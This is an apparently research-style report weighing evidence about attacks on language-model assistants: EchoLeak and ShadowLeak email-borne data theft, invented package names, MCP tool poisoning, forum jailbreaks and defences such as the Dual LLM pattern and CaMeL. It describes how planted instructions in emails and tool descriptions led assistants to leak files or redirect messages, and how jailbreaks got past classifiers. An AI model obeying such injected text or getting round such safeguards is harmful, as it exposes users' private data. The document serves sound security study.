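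Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), released the details only after Microsoft had dealt with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May and the public report to 11 June. The technical write-up, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), is now on another company's site and dated 31 May, so its date is a poor guide to when it became public.

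Each step left different evidence:

| Step | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private report, January 2025 | Aim Labs knew of the flaw by then, if the later accounts are right | Its contents, which are not public |
| Microsoft's fix, completed in May | Microsoft found the problem real enough to change its service | Whether a variant of the attack still works |
| CVE entry and Microsoft's notice | The product could disclose information to an outsider without a login or any action by the user | How often the attack worked |
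| Aim Labs' write-up, June | How the steps fitted together | Whether other products have the same flaw, and whether EchoLeak was the first of its kind |
| Reddy and Gujral's case study, September | An outside analysis of the attack and possible defences | Whether strangers could have repeated it |

The evidence that the attack worked is strong, because Microsoft could inspect its own system and had an interest in rejecting a false report. The case study, a preprint titled *EchoLeak* (2025), adds less than its academic format suggests. Reddy and Gujral, who wrote it at George Washington University, did not discover the flaw. The preprint lists Microsoft's notice as accessed on 10 August, and by then nobody outside Microsoft could have tested the unpatched service.

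The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind needs more qualification. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. EchoLeak may well be the first zero-click attack of this kind on a major product, but it was not a new type of attack. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of something already seen in "a dozen different products".

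Aim Labs also told readers that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable. A test of Copilot alone can't establish such a broad claim. In its next answer, Aim Labs offered its own protective software, and Fortune (2025) reported that Aim was offering interim protection to clients who used other AI agents.

Some support came from a similar attack on another product a few months later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool find sensitive data in a user's Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's address. Finding the same weakness in two products is better evidence that it is widespread than finding it in one, but still falls far short of showing that it affects "any application".

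Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks, according to SC Media. Microsoft is best placed to know, but outsiders have to trust its search of its own records, and customers often can't check for themselves. In ShadowLeak, for example, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in any of the customer's logs.

### Coordinated disclosure and CVE entries

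Aim Labs followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and the details come out afterwards. This protects users while the product is still vulnerable. It also gives readers better evidence than a post alone, because the vendor, which has access to the system, has examined the claim. The fix took about four months for EchoLeak, five for the 2024 Copilot flaw and two for ShadowLeak.

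The practice works less well when there is nothing simple to fix. Preamble's 2022 report concerned a weakness in how GPT-3 handled text rather than a fault in one product. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the weakness had no quick, easy fix and still existed when it went viral months later. Microsoft could block the EchoLeak route in 2025 without solving prompt injection, so a fix is evidence only about a particular attack, not the whole class.

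Approved organisations, which can include vendors, issue CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a flaw in its own product. The entry is therefore good evidence that Microsoft acknowledged the flaw, but not that anyone tested it independently. An entry from another issuer might not even show that the vendor acknowledged the flaw.

Vulnerability entries usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without privileges or any action by the user.

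Such a gap can arise when scorers agree about how an attack works but disagree about its consequences. The scoring formula combines the answers to eight questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and what damage it can do. A flaw that is easy to exploit in the way both records describe scores 7.5 if its only effect is a serious loss of confidentiality. It scores 9.3 if the scorer also decides that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker can alter some data.

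None of the eight questions covers how often an attack succeeds. The closest one is whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the only possible answers are low and high complexity. This suits ordinary software, where an exploit often either works or doesn't, but is a poor fit for a language model that follows the same planted instruction on some days and not on others.

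### Why these posts are hard to recheck

Once a vendor fixes a flaw in a hosted service, outside researchers can no longer reproduce the attack. If the flaw is in software that people install, a researcher can usually find the old version and run the attack on it. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and only Microsoft could bring back the version that Aim Labs attacked. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by the time the public could read how EchoLeak worked.

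Even without a patch, a demonstration may become impossible to repeat because the model has been withdrawn. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) gives unusually good instructions for repeating some of its attacks on GPT-3.5, including the exact version and a temperature of 0, which reduces random variation. OpenAI has since withdrawn that version. Testing a later model would not check the original result, because an attack's success rate can change between versions. In Perez and Ribeiro's experiments, the hijacking rate rose from 30.5% to 58.6% between two successive versions of GPT-3's largest model.

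Outputs also vary between runs, so a failed recheck may be weak evidence against the reported attack. NCC Group advises testers to repeat an attack several times before discarding it. If an attack works 10% of the time, a reader who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that testers should estimate the probability *p* that an attack succeeds, because an attacker needs only one success. It says an attacker is almost certain to succeed within roughly 1/*p* attempts. If attempts are independent, however, 1/*p* is the average number needed for the first success, and near-certainty takes about three times as many. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 29 give a 95% chance. To refute a claimed rate of 10%, a reader needs about 29 attempts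 on the same system, all of them failures.

Authors may also withhold details needed to check their results. Preamble kept its examples private for more than four months, and Aim Labs waited about five months before it described EchoLeak. Some authors never publish the exact text, because similar products may still be vulnerable. Withholding details is often responsible, but it means readers must rely on the author's account and perhaps the vendor's.

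People who tried an attack and failed are the hardest to find, because they are much less likely to write a post than people who succeeded. Suppose 100 hobbyists each make one attempt at an attack that works 2% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, and that person's post can be completely honest and still give readers the impression that the attack is reliable. Greshake and colleagues' remark about GitHub Copilot is useful because readers can learn from it where an attack mostly stopped working.

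### Which attacks began in posts, and which in papers

Practitioners found prompt injection and EchoLeak, but academics found many other important attacks and announced them in papers. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013, and Tramèr and colleagues described model extraction in 2016. Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from the language model GPT-2 in 2020, and Zou and colleagues used optimisation to produce jailbreak suffixes in 2023.

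Other attacks began with hobbyists or companies. Rao and colleagues trace a well-known role-play jailbreak to Reddit and cite an online post by Rumbelow and Watkins on glitch tokens. Two security companies also published early posts, Vulcan Cyber on invented package names and Invariant Labs on tool poisoning.

The table gives the earliest known public report of each attack and the earliest known paper about it. It illustrates the different routes and is not a random sample, so its proportions can't be used as estimates for the field.

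| Attack | What happens | First public report | First paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Tiny changes to an image make a neural network misread it | 2013, preprint | Same |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model by asking it many questions | 2016, reviewed conference paper | Same |
| Training-data extraction | A large language model repeats private text from its training data | 2020, preprint | Same |
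| Direct prompt injection | A user's text overrides the developer's instructions | September 2022, preprint, a week before the first posts | Same |
| Role-play jailbreaks | A user gets forbidden output by giving the model a character to play | December 2022, forum posts | 2023, preprints |
| Glitch tokens | Rare strings make a model behave strangely | February 2023, forum post | 2024, preprint |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions in a web page, email or file take over an assistant | February 2023, preprint | Same |
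| Invented package names | A model recommends software that doesn't exist, and an attacker registers the name | June 2023, company blog | June 2024, preprint |
| Optimised suffixes | A program searches for a string that makes a model answer forbidden requests | July 2023, preprint | Same |
| Tool poisoning | The description of a software tool contains instructions for the model | April 2025, company blog | 2025, preprints |
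| Zero-click data theft from an office assistant (EchoLeak) | One email makes the assistant leak a company's data | June 2025, company write-up and vendor notice | September 2025, preprint |

Of the 11 attacks, six were first reported in papers and five in posts. Only one of the papers, on model extraction, had passed peer review when it became public. The other five were still preprints, and so were grey literature in the broad sense. Anyone who waited for a reviewed paper would have missed the first report of 10 of the 11 attacks, including some discovered by academics.

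## Laboratory tests of attacks reported in blogs

Blog posts usually report that an attack worked. Researchers test it in a laboratory to find out how often it works, on which systems and under what conditions. Some tests replicate the reported attack. In others, researchers turn the idea behind a post into hundreds of new cases and try them on many models.

### From an anecdote to a rate

Researchers have to start with a claim that a test could contradict. "Web pages can hijack AI assistants" is too vague. For the soup recipe with a planted request for a poem, a testable claim would be that a named version of an assistant, with stated settings, adds a poem more often when the page contains the request than when it doesn't. The researchers should also decide what counts as a poem before seeing any output, or they may count a borderline case as a success because they were hoping for one.

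A single page shows only how the assistant handles that page, so the researchers need a varied set, say 50 pages on different subjects. They run each page several times because outputs vary. Repeats take little effort, but they can provide much less information than new pages. Suppose the researchers run each of the 50 pages ten times and get a poem in 40% of the 500 runs. If the runs are independent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. But if each page produces a poem either every time or never, the repeats add no information, and the margin is about 14 points, the same as for 50 runs.

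The control is the same set of pages without the planted line. If the assistant ends 4% of its summaries of the control pages with a poem, an attack with a 24% success rate has raised that rate by only 20 percentage points.

Finally, the researchers report the rate with its uncertainty. In the earlier example, 12 poems in 50 summaries gave a rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 37%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of studies. Comparing two models takes far more runs. Researchers need about 290 runs on each model to have a four-in-five chance of telling a 20% rate from a 30% rate.

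### Why a post and a failed test can both be right

Attacks that rarely work cause the most confusion. Suppose 100 hobbyists each try an attack that works 2% of the time. At least one of them will probably succeed. If that person blogs about it and a researcher then makes 30 tries, the researcher has a 55% chance of seeing no success (0.98³⁰). The blogger and the researcher may both have done honest, competent work, even though their conclusions seem to conflict.

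Thirty failures in a row rule out high success rates. Researchers usually report a 95% upper bound, the success rate at which that many straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. For 30 failures, it is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, or 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer, 10%. The researcher can therefore say that the attack probably works less than 10% of the time, but not that it doesn't work.

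| Tries, all of them failures | Chance of this result if the true rate is 2% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 149 | 5% | 2% |

These figures assume independent tries on the same version of the system that the blogger used. Bloggers can help most by reporting the number of failed attempts, because a researcher can then work out how many tries a fair check needs.

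### Invented package names

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, and anyone who follows the model's advice will install that code.

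Lanyado (2023), in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* on the blog of the security company Vulcan Cyber, showed that an attacker could publish a package under a name that ChatGPT had made up. He asked GPT-3.5 popular "how to" questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It recommended at least one unpublished package in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, and more than 80 of 227 about Python, or about 28% of all the questions. He then published a harmless package under one of the names, asked a similar question and got a recommendation for his own package.

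This was more evidence than most posts include, but it came from one model. Lanyado also followed each question with a request for more packages, which gave the model extra chances to invent one.

In March 2024, Lanyado extended the test to four models and five programming languages in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He reported that GPT-4 invented packages at a rate of 24.2%, GPT-3.5 at 22.2%, Cohere's model at 29.1% and Gemini at 64.5%. He did not say whether these were percentages of questions or of packages.

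In the same post, Lanyado describes an experiment on real users. Models kept recommending a package called "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded an empty one under that name. He uploaded another with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. He reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, but *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item on the post, gives more than 15,000.

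Whichever figure is right, the control could separate scanners from other users but could not show why those users wanted the package. Some public code projects recommended the package in their instructions, and the AI company Hugging Face called it in one of its own projects. Many downloads may therefore have come from people who copied a human mistake.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They gave 16 models 19,200 prompts each for Python code, and gave 14 of those models another 19,200 each for JavaScript code, for a total of 576,000 prompts. About half the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. To find the packages, the researchers looked for installation commands in the code and asked each model, in two ways, which packages the task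 needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of PyPI and npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

The models recommended 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4's rate was 4.05%, about a sixth of Lanyado's figure, and GPT-3.5's was 5.76%, about a quarter of Lanyado's figure.

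Much of this gap may come from a difference in what was counted. Spracklen and colleagues divided invented names by all recommended names, whereas Lanyado, in his first post, counted questions that produced at least one invented name. If GPT-3.5 recommends four packages per question and each has an independent 5.76% chance of being invented, 21% of questions produce at least one invented name (1 − 0.9424⁴), close to Lanyado's 22.2%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives only 15%, so something else probably contributed. Lanyado's questions also covered the programming environments Go and .NET, where he saw many invented names, some of which an attacker could not have registered.

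The measured rate also depends on how testers count. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), wrongly counting components that come with the programming language as invented packages raised the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates names that models invent unprompted from names they give in response to a leading question, such as a request for code that uses a fictional package; a test that mixes the two can produce almost any rate.

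Lanyado had overstated how often models invent names, at least when counted per package, but he may have understated how often they repeat them. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Lanyado had asked 20 questions 100 times each and reported repetition of 14% to 24%, depending on the model. Names that recur are more useful to an attacker, so the laboratory result made the threat look more serious. Because most prompts repeated the name every time or not at all, a reader who tries a blogger's example ten times will probably see ten successes or none, and neither result is a good estimate of the model's overall rate.

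By the time Spracklen and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper at USENIX Security in 2025, about two years after the first post, the models they had tested were old.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages in the models' output did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, was not much worse than the others, unlike earlier open models.

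The ranking of the models depended on whether the rate was calculated per package or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%), mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The comparison with 2024 is inexact because Churilov took package names from the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Churilov's first figures, 4.6% to 6.1%, were too high. They fell by about a fifth after he checked the live registries and stopped counting some correct code as errors.

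Churilov also has some evidence on whether publishing such research helps attackers. His list of package names that all five models invent became public by mistake. In the main comparison, people registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones within about six months. This is no sign of harm, but with so few names the study could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to at least about 10.5%. People registered 25 of all 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

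Most invented names are probably useless to attackers. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used prompts from real chatbot conversations and found 47 invented names among the 403 Python modules (units of code that a program loads) in five newer models' answers. It describes the errors as mostly one-offs. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 of the 2,282 names, and those are the names that could catch users of several companies' products.

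### Poisoned tool descriptions

An assistant that uses outside tools receives a description of each tool and treats it as guidance. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) passes these descriptions from the tool's operator to the model, and the user often sees only a shortened version. An operator can therefore hide instructions for the model in a description, an attack called tool poisoning.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* introduced the attack on 1 April 2025 with two demonstrations on Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. In one, the description of a tool for adding numbers made the assistant read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor asked the user for confirmation but did not show what the assistant was about to send. In the other, the description of a malicious tool made the assistant send every message to the attacker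 when it used a trusted email tool.

The post includes screenshots but doesn't give the number of attempts or the model version. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the susceptible companies, though both demonstrations used Cursor. Invariant Labs recommended its own security software as a remedy. As with EchoLeak, the post is good evidence that the attack could work on one product but weak evidence about other products.

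Less than five months later, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported a test on many models. The researchers took 353 real tools from 45 real MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to assistants, and added poisoned tools. Language models helped to write the attacks, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Each case paired a poisoned description with an ordinary user request. The paper gives the total as 1,348 cases, but the three figures in its breakdown add up to 1,497. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction.

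The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for one version of Qwen3 to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Invariant Labs' second demonstration used this type of attack, so the test strongly supports the claim that the weakness is not limited to Cursor.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. They have good evidence that reasoning, the step-by-step work that some models do before they answer, increases vulnerability. Switching it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence on size is weaker, because the rate did not rise steadily as the models got larger. With reasoning on, it was 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the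 largest.

The definition of success also affects the average. If a model called the poisoned tool itself, Wang and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, because such a call is easier to notice. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures. If that share holds across all 20 settings, counting them as successes would raise the average to about 48%. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeat runs, so some smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

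Later tests used other models and other versions of the attack. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) ran complete attacks on four older OpenAI models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on a related protocol. *COPEX* (2026) tried 25 attacks on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Test | Attack | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCPTox* | Hidden instructions make the model misuse a legitimate tool | 20 settings, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% |
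| *MCP Pitfall Lab* | Tool poisoning, over a complete run | Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 22.6% |
| *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* | Misleading wording in a tool's description | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% to 59% over five attacks |
| *COPEX* | Poisoned descriptions cause unnecessary calls to other tools | Nine models | 51.9% |

The rates in the table are not evidence of a trend over time, because they measure different attacks. The terminology also differs between sources. *COPEX* uses "tool poisoning" for fake validation results that get past a security check, and lists the attack closest to Invariant Labs' under "dependency injection".

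GPT-4o-mini followed the poisoned descriptions in 61.8% of cases in *MCPTox* but in 25.0% of 216 runs in *MCP Pitfall Lab*. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 20% to 31%, so chance can't explain the gap. It probably comes from differences in the test cases and the definition of success. A success rate therefore applies to a model on a particular test, and readers should distrust one reported for the model alone.

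*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* has better evidence on change between generations of models, because it used the same attacks on both. Newer models resisted misleading wording somewhat better. The average success rate fell in three of the five attacks that used it, for example from 35% to 17%, and stayed the same in two. Two other attacks relied mainly on the presence of a malicious tool rather than its wording, and they still worked 94% and 100% of the time. Better models may therefore help against attacks that depend on how a model reads text, but not against those that depend on the protocol.

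Researchers have also tested Cursor, the product in the original post, again. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, tested seven products that use MCP. They found strong safeguards in Claude Desktop, but Cursor was still highly susceptible to attacks through hidden tool inputs and from one tool to another, the two weaknesses that Invariant Labs had shown. A companion paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), dates the tests to November 2025, seven months after the post, and lists exact product versions, which makes the tests much easier to repeat.

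### Jailbreak prompts from forums

Jailbreaks often spread through forums, where users copy and adapt one another's prompts. Shen and colleagues (2023) published an early academic study of prompts shared this way. To test such a prompt, researchers combine it with a fixed set of requests that the model should refuse. As a control, they also send the same requests without the prompt. If a model answers 45 of 100 requests with the prompt and 10 without it, the prompt has raised the answer rate by 35 percentage points, not 45. Forum users seldom run the control, so they may credit an elaborate prompt with an answer that the model would have given anyway.

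Results from 2023 are weak evidence about current systems, partly because companies now add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. More recently, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's Claude models for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). The jailbreaks came from bug bounty reports, expert testers at the UK and US AI safety institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen hid the request in a cipher, and the other nine used techniques such as role play and planted instructions.

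The researchers tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Most jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers. A few succeeded much more often, and an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through in 92% to 100% of cases.

With only 25 requests, these figures are rough. A jailbreak that failed all 25 times could have a true success rate as high as 11%, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 89%. None of the three sources was a forum, so the study doesn't measure forum prompts as a group. The results suggest that a jailbreak's fame is a poor guide to whether it still works on a protected system.

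### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden request but give a vague or wrong answer. Souly and colleagues (2024), who created the StrongREJECT benchmark, found that many jailbreaks reported as successful had produced poor answers. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to answer 60 of 100 requests, but only 15 of the answers are correct and specific. A blogger who counts every answer would report a 60% success rate, while a researcher who counts only the useful ones would report 15%. Screenshots are especially weak evidence of success because most readers can't tell whether a confident technical answer is correct.

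Zhu and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses under a jailbreak, which they call the "jailbreak tax". They used five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences, with the model's score without a jailbreak as the control. They credit Souly and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues with establishing the idea.

The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its score when jailbroken. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered that model's score by only about 2%. Ciphers accounted for much of the difference between models, because Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question and so could not answer it, while stronger models could do both.

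Both findings can be right. Many jailbreaks of older or weaker models probably did yield poor answers, so a reader could often dismiss an alarming screenshot. There is much less reason to do that with the best models of 2026. Unless a test shows otherwise, a reader should assume that a jailbreak that gets one of these models to comply can also produce a competent answer.

The true loss may be larger than 7.7% in some uses. Performance fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. Writing a complete plan is also harder than choosing an answer from a list, so the loss there may be larger.

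The scoring may also inflate the jailbroken models' results. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. This is a reasonable way to model an attacker who can try all ten, but the best of ten noisy scores is too high on average. If ten equally good methods each have random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Scoring the control the same way would remove most of this bias.

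The researchers tested only Claude models. Most of their jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, so the result applies better to strong attacks than to typical ones. Anthropic's role is less worrying than usual because the finding is awkward for a company that sells these models and relies on their safeguards.

### Products, permissions and users

Laboratory tests usually leave out much of what stands between a model's output and actual harm. In *MCPTox*, an attack succeeded if the model merely proposed a harmful action. No private file left anyone's computer, and no user had a chance to object. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies with public code or data and 11 sets of security tests in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*. Most of the evidence concerned a single agent, with less on attacks that persist over time or involve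 several agents or people. The studies also used different measures of success and seldom tested defences against attackers who adapt.

The product around a model can affect the risk of an attack as much as the model does. The companion paper lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model in Claude Desktop, Continue and Cline, three of the seven products. Yet Huang and colleagues rated the risk as low to medium for Claude Desktop, medium to high for Continue and high for Cline. These ratings are rough because they come from published reports about the products, not the team's own tests. But they fit the products' designs, since Claude Desktop asks for permission before most dangerous steps and lets the model do less by itself. A blog post that says "Claude" fell for an attack should therefore also name the product.

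Other organisations' rules can also stop an attack that works in the laboratory. After Churilov sent PyPI his earlier list of more than 100 Python names, its security staff replied that an outsider could register only 41 of them. Even an attack that works on most models harms few people if few attackers use it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that a scan of a random sample of 83 MCP servers found tool poisoning in 5.5%.

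Users are the hardest part to simulate. Many products ask the user for approval before an assistant runs a command, which should stop some attacks. But Huang and colleagues warn that people tire of these requests and approve several at once, and in Invariant Labs' demonstration the approval box did not show the stolen data. A test without a user can't capture either effect.

Because of these gaps, a laboratory rate can be higher or lower than the real risk. Suppose a model follows a poisoned description 36.5% of the time, the product allows half of the resulting actions, and users approve a fifth of those. The attack then succeeds in 3.65% of requests, a tenth of the laboratory rate. But if the poisoned tool stays connected for 50 requests, and the outcomes are independent, the attack has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

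## Laboratory tests of defences proposed by practitioners

Practitioners also use blogs to propose defences. A claim that a defence works needs more evidence than a claim that an attack works, because one genuine success is enough to show that an attack works, but blocking every known attack doesn't prove that a defence will stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

Suppose a company tests a filter on 300 known prompt injections and the filter blocks them all. If future attacks resembled those 300, their success rate would probably be below 1%. But attackers who fail will change their text until something gets through, so future attacks won't resemble the 300. This is why researchers use adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

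Testers should report the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes, as well as the attack success rate. A filter that deletes every email would stop all attacks by email, but the assistant could no longer do any task that requires reading email.

### From a blog post to CaMeL

The programmer who named prompt injection also proposed an early defence. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

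1. The privileged model asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores it under a label. The privileged model sees only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever the label stands for.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary, which the controller stores under a second label.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show the user the text under the second label.

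If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything.

Willison proposed the design without test results and called it "pretty bad". He pointed out that a summary could still trick the user into copying private data to an attacker's site. The design also makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

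*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes another weakness. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the wrong address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though its plan was correct.

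The same researchers built a system called CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads untrusted text. Special software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It also records who may read each value, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Before each use of a tool, the software checks these records against security policies. A policy might allow emails to trusted addresses and require the user's approval for any other. In the example, Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so the software would not send the document there without asking the user.

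Unlike a filter, CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack. Willison wrote that it was the first prompt injection defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees. He also admitted that he liked it partly because it built on his own work.

### What CaMeL costs

The CaMeL team tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Two members of the team had helped to create AgentDojo. The team wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) later summarised CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks at "comparable task performance".

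Other researchers have since tested CaMeL and confirmed that it stops nearly all the attacks, but they found that it completes far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system SecureClaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security policies switched on, about half as many as the design that paper proposes.

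Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared five models with and without CaMeL, using attacks that adjusted to the defence:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
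| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL lowered task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL prevented attacks that otherwise succeeded more than half the time, but with Claude-Haiku-4.5, it lowered attack success by only about 1 point and task completion by 30.

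These figures may make CaMeL look less practical than it is. All three papers present or include a rival system by their own authors, who benefit if CaMeL looks impractical. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance, and the five models in the table are all small or cheap. The tests may also have used different policies, and the choice of policies greatly affects the results.

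Some of the tasks that agents fail under CaMeL are ones a secure assistant should refuse. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, so the agent has to follow instructions from the page. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes another team's observation that many of the tasks involve "flows that no secure policy would admit". Still, three separate groups found a large loss of utility, so a claim that CaMeL provides security with almost no such loss would need strong evidence about a particular model and set of tasks.

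### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but in many newer products one agent gives work to several others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a system can be open to attack even if CaMeL protects every agent. It also proves that, under a mild assumption, this applies to any system of the kind studied that has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data.

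The researchers had already built an attack that worked against the original CaMeL, but their measured attack success rates look much less worrying. On a benchmark of tasks for several agents, the rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with an extended version designed to close the gap. A reader who saw only the 0.2% might conclude that the original CaMeL was good enough. An average over a benchmark's attacks is weak evidence of how well a system resists an attack designed for it.

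CaMeL also checks each action separately. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeL has no natural way to express this rule because the rule applies to the whole run. Their extension checks the agent's plan before any tool runs, though it may reject some safe plans.

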